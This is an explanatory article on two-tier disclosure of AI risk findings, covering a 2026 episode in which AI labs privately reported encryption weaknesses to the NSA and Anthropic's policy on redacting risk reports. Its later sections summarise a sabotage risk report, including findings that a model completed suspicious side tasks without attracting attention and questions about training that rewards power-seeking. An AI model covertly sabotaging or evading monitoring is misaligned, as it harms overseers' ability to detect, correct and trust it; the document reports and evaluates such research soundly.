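# Public Summaries and Restricted Briefings on AI Risks

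## What is two-tier disclosure, and why is it used?

Two-tier disclosure is the practice of giving the full account of a sensitive finding to a small group and a reduced account to everyone else. Governments have long handled intelligence this way, and companies that build advanced AI systems now do the same with findings about their systems' dangerous capabilities. A developer might learn that a new model can help an amateur with a step towards making a biological weapon. Officials and a few outside experts would get the test report, and the public would get a summary of a page or a paragraph.

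The restricted version is the full text or briefing, and the restricted tier is the people and bodies who may see it. The public summary is the version anyone may read. For AI, it is often a risk report, which is a developer's written assessment of the catastrophic risks its systems pose. There can be more than two versions. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides for a public version of each risk report, a version for employees with ordinary clearance, and a nearly complete one for outside reviewers. For most purposes, though, the main distinction is between people who can read the evidence and people who cannot.

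Much of the vocabulary comes from government. Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform US system with three levels. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. A security clearance is the government's finding that a person may handle such material. To see it, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that a lawful government task requires access to that particular information.

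### The forms it takes

In the simplest form, redaction, the author writes one document and removes passages before publishing it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most capable AI models, lets companies redact the documents it requires them to publish. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and keep the removed material for five years. Anthropic likewise promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public risk report. Readers can therefore see where material is missing, and sometimes how much. A similar form is the classified addendum, in which officials move the classified material to an annex and leave the body of the document whole. Obama's order requires this, or a version at the lowest possible level of classification, whenever practicable.

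A separately written summary does not show where information has been left out. It is usually easier to read than a redacted document, and nobody can guess at the secret from the shape of a black bar. But the summary can also omit a caveat, the phrase that states the limits of a judgment or the confidence behind it, without any sign that it is missing. Someone other than the developer can write the summary. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that where detailed publication would be dangerous, companies give their full methods and results to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies, and that the institutes write the public summaries.

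In the loosest form, the public gets an announcement, while officials receive the substance in a briefing, either in person or in papers that stay confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) came close to this when they announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography and had reported them to the US government. An oral briefing is the hardest restricted version to check afterwards, because there may be no full text to compare with the public statement.

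### One finding in two versions

In a hypothetical study, a developer recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and asks each to plan a hazardous biological procedure. All of them can use the internet, and twenty can also use a new AI model. Expert graders find 11 workable plans in the group with the model and 3 in the group without it.

The restricted version is a 30-page report. The public summary has two sentences: "In a controlled study, our model gave people without scientific training meaningful help in planning a hazardous biological task. With the safeguards we have added, we consider the remaining risk low."

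| | Restricted version | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model helps novices substantially; the remaining risk is low if one new filter holds | The model gives "meaningful help"; the remaining risk is low |
| Confidence | Moderate: one small study, and the graders disagreed about five plans | Absent |
| Method | Recruitment, time limits, grading rules, which safeguards were off | "A controlled study" |
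| Numbers | 11 of 20 against 3 of 20, a gap of 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 67 | Absent |
| Dangerous detail | The steps where the model helped most, the prompts that worked, known ways round the filter | Absent |

Both sentences of the summary are true, but a member of the public cannot tell from them whether the model's effect is modest or enormous, or that "low" depends on a single filter. Most of what the developer left out would be of little use to an attacker and could have gone into the summary almost whole. The exceptions are the bottom row and perhaps part of the grading rules, since a description of a good plan would help an attacker make one.

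*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly sorts what a developer can share about its internal tests into three levels. Minimal disclosure consists of assertions about the tests. Substantial disclosure adds the method, sample size and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure extends to full reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to the paper, the hazard comes mainly from detailed transcripts. The invented summary is minimal disclosure on this scale, and much of what its readers lack falls under substantial disclosure. The 2025 proposal on safety institutes would accept even less as a bare minimum, a statement of whether a model crossed a given capability threshold, without exact scores.

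### Reasons for withholding

Authors keep things back for several reasons, and a public reader has much better grounds to accept some of them than others.

The best reason to withhold detail is that it would help an attacker. Withholding it protects readers too, and those who will never attack anything lose little by not knowing which prompts get past a filter. Both legal texts allow for this. US officials may classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and a developer in California may redact what it must to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This reason usually justifies withholding the method of attack but not the conclusion, although sometimes just knowing that a weakness exists can show a skilled attacker where to look.

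Most readers can also accept withholding information to protect a source. An intelligence agency shields an informant, and an AI developer might shield an employee who raised an alarm or a partner who shared data in confidence. Exposed sources may be harmed, and others stop talking. Obama's order exempts information that would identify a human source from its ordinary time limits on secrecy. The only other information it treats this way is key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. But hiding a source makes a claim harder for readers to judge than removing a recipe does, because they would examine the source to decide whether to believe the claim. An author can partly make up for this by describing the kind of source and how reliable it has been, without naming it.

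Trade secrets are a more doubtful reason for redaction. Anthropic's policy and the California law both allow it, and the practical argument is that a company that had to publish its training methods alongside every safety finding would be slower to let outsiders examine its work. But the secrecy benefits the company, while the reader bears part of the risk. It seems fair to accept redactions of details that have no bearing on how dangerous the system is. Readers have no particular reason to accept them when the proprietary detail is itself the evidence, such as when the validity of a test depends on what the model was trained on. And since a company can lose customers over a failed safety test, it may struggle to tell whether it is protecting a method or its reputation.

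Fear of panic is an even weaker reason to withhold information. Public alarm is not among the eight subject categories that can be classified under Obama's order, and neither the California law nor Anthropic's policy names it, though Anthropic's list is expressly open-ended. The argument assumes that people would act worse if they knew more, and those people have no chance to answer it. Holding the news for a few days until a repair or clear instructions are ready is easier to defend, but that justifies only a delay with an end date, not a permanently less detailed summary.

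Outsiders have no reason to accept embarrassment as grounds for withholding information. Obama's order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to companies. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers with access like an employee's. The developer could redact sensitive information from the evaluators' reports but could not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

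A reader may accept a reason for withholding information in principle and still have no way to know whether it was the real one. An official hiding a blunder will cite national security, and a company will cite trade secrets or public safety, but an honest author would cite the same reasons. On paper, the rules favour openness. Under Obama's order, an official with significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, but this rule creates no rights that a court could review.

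### Compared with publishing everything, or nothing

If the author publishes everything, anyone can check the work. Charnock and colleagues point out that a detailed report lets readers find gaps in the reasoning and distinguish well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and that other developers can learn from it. But publishing everything takes more work, could expose weaknesses before anyone has fixed them, and would probably make companies less willing to host evaluators.

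Full secrecy exposes nothing and is the easiest arrangement for a developer to agree to, but the public can't exert pressure over problems it has never heard of. A secret is "deep" if outsiders don't know it exists. Two-tier disclosure creates a "shallow" secret, where people know that somebody is withholding something from them, so they can ask about it, argue over it or take precautions. This is probably the strongest argument for two-tier disclosure over full secrecy.

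A developer can also brief officials without informing the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, describes one developer that aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk. The same developer does not commit to publishing evaluation reports when it releases a model, so the public depends on the government to disclose such risks.

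The most limited form of public disclosure is a statement that a review took place. Charnock and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security if people assume the result was good. A summary also describes the scope of the work, the main findings, the access the evaluators had and the limits of what they could establish. Outsiders still cannot weigh the evidence, and there may be pressure to leave out some findings, such as a near miss that revealed an important weakness. Some agreements might also include an exit clause that could let the developer block the findings altogether, in which case the public would know only that a review had happened.

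Partial disclosure has a drawback that silence and full publication don't share. It encourages people to rely on a summary without letting them check it for mistakes. A bad summary can leave readers more confident than the people who saw the evidence, as the US government's 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons did.

Charnock and colleagues favour detailed public reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions and a note from the evaluators on whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. This is still two-tier disclosure, because the developer and the evaluators keep a fuller version. When findings contain truly dangerous detail, complete publication is rarely an option, and the practical dispute is over how much the public version should include.

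### State secrecy and company confidentiality

The word "confidential" has very different force on a government document than on a company's. A US official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall within a listed subject, and an official with the proper authority must be able to identify or describe the damage that its release would do. A company needs no such authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (2023), information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Those steps can include nondisclosure agreements and limiting access to people who "need to know", a phrase that governments also use.

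The penalties differ more. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, explain that no single US statute makes every leak a crime, so prosecutors rely on several, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917. Disclosing national defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison, as can disclosing certain classified information about codes and cryptographic systems. Passing defence secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some circumstances, death. Many of these provisions apply to everyone, including people who never signed an agreement. Mulligan and Elsea found that, up to 2023, no defendant had won acquittal on the ground that the public interest justified the leak, and the United States had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked information.

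A company whose trade secrets are misused mostly has to sue. Under the U.S. *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, it can ask a federal court for an injunction and damages, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages if the misuse was wilful and malicious. Prison is also possible, but the offence is theft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the maximum sentence is ten years for commercial theft of a trade secret and fifteen for stealing one to benefit a foreign government.

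Trade-secret law also leaves others free to discover the same information, since the 2016 act permits reverse engineering and independent derivation. If a university group independently finds a flaw that a developer has kept secret, the developer's trade-secret claim doesn't stop the group from publishing it. However, a trade secret can last as long as its owner keeps it secret, while Obama's order prohibits indefinite classification. Information is usually classified for ten years, or up to twenty-five if its sensitivity requires it.

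Lawmakers can override a company's confidentiality rules. The California law bars developers of the most capable models from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Company confidentiality and government classification can also cover the same fact. When a developer reports a finding to a federal agency, the agency can classify its own documents about it if they meet the order's tests. An official who then leaks those documents risks prosecution, while an engineer at the company who talks about the original test might face only a lawsuit.

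## What happened with the encryption weaknesses AI found in 2026?

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and state secrets by scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, though nobody has proved that they are hard. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because capable people have attacked it for years and failed. If someone then finds a faster attack, every product that uses the algorithm becomes weaker at once, and engineers have to replace it wherever it runs, which can take years.

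In 2026, researchers at American AI companies found encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies privately told the US government. The public learned of the weaknesses months later, through a series of short statements that left out most of the substance.

### Private reports and a request to pause

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google held private conversations with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the summer. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the center evaluates AI models. The companies told them that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing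 power.

VandeHei names no source for this, and the companies' account is narrower. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" and had reported them promptly. They did not mention Google. They also said they were withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how prompt the reports were.

The government responded by asking for a pause. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times story that the NSA asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The Times cited people familiar with the matter. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that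 China could steal the work and use it to help break encryption.

Faisal reported that, as of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. In their statement the next day, the companies didn't mention the request or announce a pause. On 7 December, Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, cited a Reuters report that the agency was still considering limits on such work.

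This was a deep secret for several months, but it began to come out in late November, at first through rumour. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes speculation that AI models were close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer were yes, much of modern encryption could be at risk. Another rumour was that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. According to Faisal, the pause request came before that rumour, so the rumour cannot have prompted it.

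*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the viral rumours had proved overblown. But on 30 November Anthropic published a real result, a theoretical attack on the "lattice" mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. It was unrelated to the secret findings, but few readers could have known that when the government spoke two days later.

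### The two government statements of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA issued its own press release, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the opening. The same day, the NSA published a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director. In both texts, officials disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Officials described the danger differently in the two texts.

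| | NSA alone | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks | Industry and the general public |
| Danger | A "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | No "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography |
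| Source of the danger | The AI discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computers | Recent AI advances |
| Timing | No date for an attack, but adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later | A "current assessment", made in consultation with the companies |
| Request | Accelerate the transition immediately | Upgrade "expeditiously" |

The two judgments are logically compatible. Read strictly, the joint statement denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. A significant threat could still be immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away.

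Readers also differ in how long their secrets must last. Suppose, for illustration, that a practical attack arrives in 2036. A diplomatic cable sent in 2026 might need to stay secret for twenty-five years, so an adversary who recorded it could read it fifteen years too early. A payment card number sent on the same day will have expired long before the attack. The shopper therefore has very little to worry about, but the people who run the cable network have an urgent problem now, because every message they send with the old algorithm is another one an adversary could record and later read.

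But this explanation is incomplete. In its release, the NSA also pointed out that critical infrastructure and nearly every other part of modern technology depend on cryptography, so the danger it described was not limited to classified networks. Ordinary people also have information that needs to stay secret for a long time, such as medical records. And anyone could read both texts, whatever their intended audiences.

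Both statements are probably true, but the officials should have explained how they fit together, since the NSA had put its name to both on the same day. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quoted the reassuring phrase and the alarming one in consecutive paragraphs without explaining why they differed.

British officials addressed both audiences in one text. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up their migration. For most users and systems, he recommended general cyber resilience and a "measured approach". Readers can see which group they belong to without learning anything about the weaknesses.

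The NSA's instructions were more detailed than its description of the problem. Otto lists the main ones: inventory the public-key algorithms in use, modernise key-management infrastructure, deal with equipment that nobody can patch, and move web services to the current version of the protocol that secures them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the agency told operators to find and remove several methods it doesn't approve for government use. The agency did not claim that anyone had broken those methods, and it had not approved them for national security systems in the first place. It also suggested that larger versions of some established algorithms might serve as a stopgap.

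### The companies, the standards body and the labs

Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's guidance and promised to help organisations follow it. Their two-sentence text, published as Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), doesn't mention AI, any discovery or any threat.

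The joint statement still caused alarm. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*, reported that many observers wondered whether the danger to existing encryption had already arrived. Part of the reason was that eight large companies, several of them fierce rivals, had signed together, which rarely happens. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, then wrote in posts quoted by Tsai that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that the company could not yet give all the details.

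The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, responded next. In a notice late on the afternoon of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to accelerate their transition aggressively, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and said it would re-examine how long the older algorithms would remain adequate.

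As far as anyone could tell, the research that the notice described as "reported" by Anthropic was the lattice work the company had published three days earlier. A worried reader could easily misread the institute's confidence as a judgment on the secret findings, which the notice did not clearly address.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the Financial Times reported on 3 December that unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms currently in use, and that it posed no immediate threat. His remarks show that a second government had assessed and accepted the claim, but they may not show that it had independent evidence, because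 the NSA had briefed the British centre.

On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the outline. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said the findings did not affect the institute's post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public and had no connection to the lattice papers. The companies disclosed that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The White House promoted the statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

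### What the public learned, and what it did not

By the end of that week, a member of the public could have pieced together the following from official texts:

- Weaknesses exist in some widely used cryptography, and at least two AI labs found them separately.
- The weaknesses are mathematical, so replacing the algorithm is the remedy.
- The post-quantum standards do not share them.
- Organisations should move to those standards quickly, beginning with their most sensitive systems.
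- The government and the labs see no immediate threat to the public.

The labs and the government kept back the following:

- the algorithms affected
- the methods of attack
- the cost of an attack, in computing power or money
- the dates of the discoveries, and any estimate of when an attack might become practical.

For most readers, the most important missing detail is how much computation an attack needs, because "weakness" covers such a wide range. If the best known attack on a cipher takes 2^128 steps, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need around ten trillion years to complete it. If somebody found a method that took 2^100 steps, cryptographers could fairly call the cipher broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. It would need two weeks for a method that took 2^80 steps. A press release could describe either discovery as a weakness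 in the underlying mathematics.

The phrase "not an immediate threat" gives only a very rough idea of what an attack would cost, and the official texts offered nothing more exact. VandeHei's report that the labs thought they could plausibly succeed with enough computing power is a little more informative, but it gives no number either. Publishing a figure would show a rival how much there was to find, which is a reason to withhold it, but it would help an attacker far less than publishing the method. The authors could have published a broad category, such as whether the attack was beyond everyone's means today or only beyond those of ordinary criminals. They didn't explain why they published neither a figure nor a category.

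The case for withholding the methods is much stronger. Replacing the affected algorithms takes time, so publishing a method would give attackers a head start on nearly everyone. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to assess. Naming them would tell attackers what to target, but also tell system owners what to replace first. Outsiders had also already begun guessing which algorithms were affected because of the NSA's instructions.

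### Effects

Investors reacted within days. Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Cryptocurrencies depend on cryptography to prove who owns what, so some nervousness was reasonable. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that the owners of four Bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoin to more secure address formats within hours of the government's warning. It isn't possible to say how much of the fall came from the official statements, because the rumours and Anthropic's lattice papers reached investors in the same few days.

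Specialists disagreed about how serious the news was, and most had no way to find out. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and came as a surprise. The experts Geller (2026) consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to upgrade quickly. Prince, who had received a briefing, urged people not to underestimate the matter. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the upgrade a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency and thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

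Some of the press connected the warning to the wrong discovery. Otto presented the NSA's push as a response to the lattice research, a connection the labs ruled out three days later. On the same day as Otto, Matishak and Martin reported that the connection was unclear, because the NSA had written of "companies" in the plural and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. An outsider could learn that much by reading closely, but the officials could have prevented the confusion with one sentence. They could have done so without harming security, since the labs published that sentence on 5 December.

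The clearest practical effect was on Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Both had expected to take several more years to migrate their systems, but they now plan to finish by the middle of 2027, and to move the most critical ones before that. Because the companies know what they found, the new schedule is useful evidence of how seriously they take it, and probably better evidence than the wording of the statements. It doesn't imply that an attack will be practical by 2027, because a company with valuable secrets would want to migrate well before an attack became practical.

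Other deadlines predated the December warning. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In March, Google moved its own target to 2029. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the transition, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, but Otto describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. The discoveries made the existing programme more urgent and may still change its dates.

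### Soghoian's criticism and the defence

The privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) published the fullest criticism, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, on 4 December, the day before the labs' joint statement. It is largely about who stayed silent. The standards institute, which ought to be the civilian authority, had issued only one notice, which named no algorithms and was not linked from its home page or news pages. Academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet about the undisclosed findings. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had sworn secrecy. If they spoke, they risked losing access to information about the most significant event of their careers.

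That left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, even though many cryptographers regard it as a malicious actor. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 had shown that the agency put backdoors into hardware and standards. People who distrust the NSA now had to rely on it or on what Soghoian calls breadcrumbs. These included Prince's posts, an anonymous tip passed on by another well-known security expert, and one engineer's attempt to work out the affected algorithms from the agency's instructions.

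Soghoian also worried about what panicked organisations would do, and drew a comparison with the Y2K upgrades of the late 1990s, when programmers had years to plan and test repairs to software that could not handle the year 2000. Organisations that replace their encryption in a hurry will spend more and can knock important systems offline. On this view, a vague warning does harm even when its advice is sound, because people can't tell which systems are at risk and which can wait.

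Anthropic and OpenAI mainly defended doing the research. They argued that they test models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving attempts to break them. The labs also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

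An unnamed US official defended the handling of the news, telling Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were not being drained and that "The world is not ending". The official added that the worst outcomes were even less likely as long as companies and the government worked together. VandeHei had written of a "secret regulatory regime" because the NSA also reviews unreleased models without publicity, but he considered the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

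These arguments support secrecy about methods quite well but are less convincing as a defence of the months of silence. If adversaries are likely to make the same discoveries, secrecy gives defenders only limited time, and they can use it only if they know there is a reason to hurry. A hospital that bought long-lived equipment in September did not know this. It could already have read public advice to choose post-quantum products, though, so it probably lacked a sense of urgency more than guidance. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which may help explain why the first statements were so inconsistent.

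The labs' statement answered some of Soghoian's complaints by establishing who had made the discoveries and separating them from the lattice papers. It did not address the question Soghoian considered most basic, whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses. If the agency had found them earlier and kept them for its own use, the rushed migration might have been avoidable. Soghoian did not claim that this had happened, and noted that only people with access to classified information could say. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", but the NSA had briefed Whitehouse's agency.

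## What do AI developers leave out of published risk reports?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to say about the encryption weaknesses as events unfolded, in consultation with the government, but Anthropic has a written policy for regular reports on the dangers of its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out what a risk report must cover, what the company may remove before publication and who reads the full text. The policy is voluntary and, unlike the redaction rules in California's law, can change whenever Anthropic's board approves. The company issued four revisions between April and July 2026.

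### What a report must contain

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released. It also covers any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from automated AI research or from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic must explain which catastrophic threats it considered and how it chose them. For each model, it must give evidence about capabilities and behaviour, including test results, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must also estimate the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and say why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

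In each report, Anthropic must disclose notable cases where its safeguards differed from what it described in the previous one, and any safety goals it missed. It must also review decisions it made between reports to start using a powerful model internally. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its share of that risk is small, it must compare itself with competitors.

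These rules specify the topics and let the company decide how much detail to give. Anthropic could describe a test in one sentence or in ten pages and comply either way. A company can therefore leave a lot of evidence out of a report without redacting anything, and the duty to mark redactions does not apply to evidence that was never in the text.

### The permitted grounds

The policy names four grounds for redaction:

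- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations
- intellectual property, including technical details of models and training methods
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals.

The list is open-ended, and the company can create a legal obligation for itself by promising confidentiality in a contract. It says it will try to give a brief reason for each redaction, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

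Anthropic previously allowed redactions on fewer grounds. In a pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) gave only two, a direct increase in the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity where publication would reveal more than the public benefit justified. Under its current policy, Anthropic will aim to minimise redactions, but the listed grounds no longer require weighing commercial sensitivity against public benefit. Instead, Anthropic asks outside reviewers, when there are any, whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's interests and society's.

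### Who reads the full text

| Reader | What the policy promises |
|---|---|
| Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, with the internal feedback on it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it |
| At least 200 employees | The final report without redactions |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report |
| Outside reviewers, in a full external review | Everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights |
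| The public | A redacted report that discloses the existence of each redaction |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, to help keep the company to its public mission.

The figure of 200 dates from July. Before then, the policy promised the unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. Staff who think the public version hides too much can raise concerns, including anonymously, but this doesn't settle whether employees are a sufficient audience.

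Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

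Anthropic's policy does not require an outside review for models below the capability threshold, however much of the evidence the company redacts. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed that threshold, so the policy did not require one.

When a full review takes place, the reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company should avoid teams whose income depends entirely on AI developers. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say whether they accept the stated reasons for the redactions and whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report. They may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct.

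The trust can request an outside review of all or part of the report even when the two conditions are not met. It gained this power in April, along with the right to approve the reviewers and a guarantee of regular briefings, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). But the review may be private, and the policy does not give the trust the power to restore redacted passages.

### Five redactions in the sabotage report

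The best evidence on what Anthropic removes comes from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. The report assessed the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developers in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the full text. It reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026).

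METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, counts five redacted passages, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR mostly accepted these labels, but it considered one of the four commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. It thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Still, it judged that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for the company and tell the public little more about the risk.

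METR wrote that the redacted information in the five passages "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and its answers led METR to revise several criticisms. METR had initially found a significant gap in the evidence on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. It downgraded this to a minor issue after Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that Anthropic's staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research.

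Anthropic wrote in its public report that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately, but did not say in the report, that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

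This material had no redaction marks because Anthropic had never put it in the report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have included it. The five redactions easily passed METR's test, but the test did not cover the omissions that had affected METR's criticisms.

### The automated-research section of the February report

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the company's first under version 3.0 of the policy. It openly marks at least one large gap, listing appendix 7.7 in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can't tell what the appendix was about, and since the next one starts on the same page, they can't estimate its length either.

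In the risk report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to take over research and development, so the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, though METR still had the five sabotage passages from its earlier review. The section's main weakness was that it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of 16 employees.

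Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw the questions and found that the most sceptical answer offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero.

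Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, the technical document it publishes with a release, that five of the sixteen survey participants had at first given a higher answer. Staff followed up with those five in direct messages, and Anthropic told METR privately that one of them never directly answered the question as intended. METR concluded that the published sentence was inaccurate and that Anthropic should have reported fifteen answers below 50% and one participant who gave no direct answer. METR dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had also left the word "modest" out of the report, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

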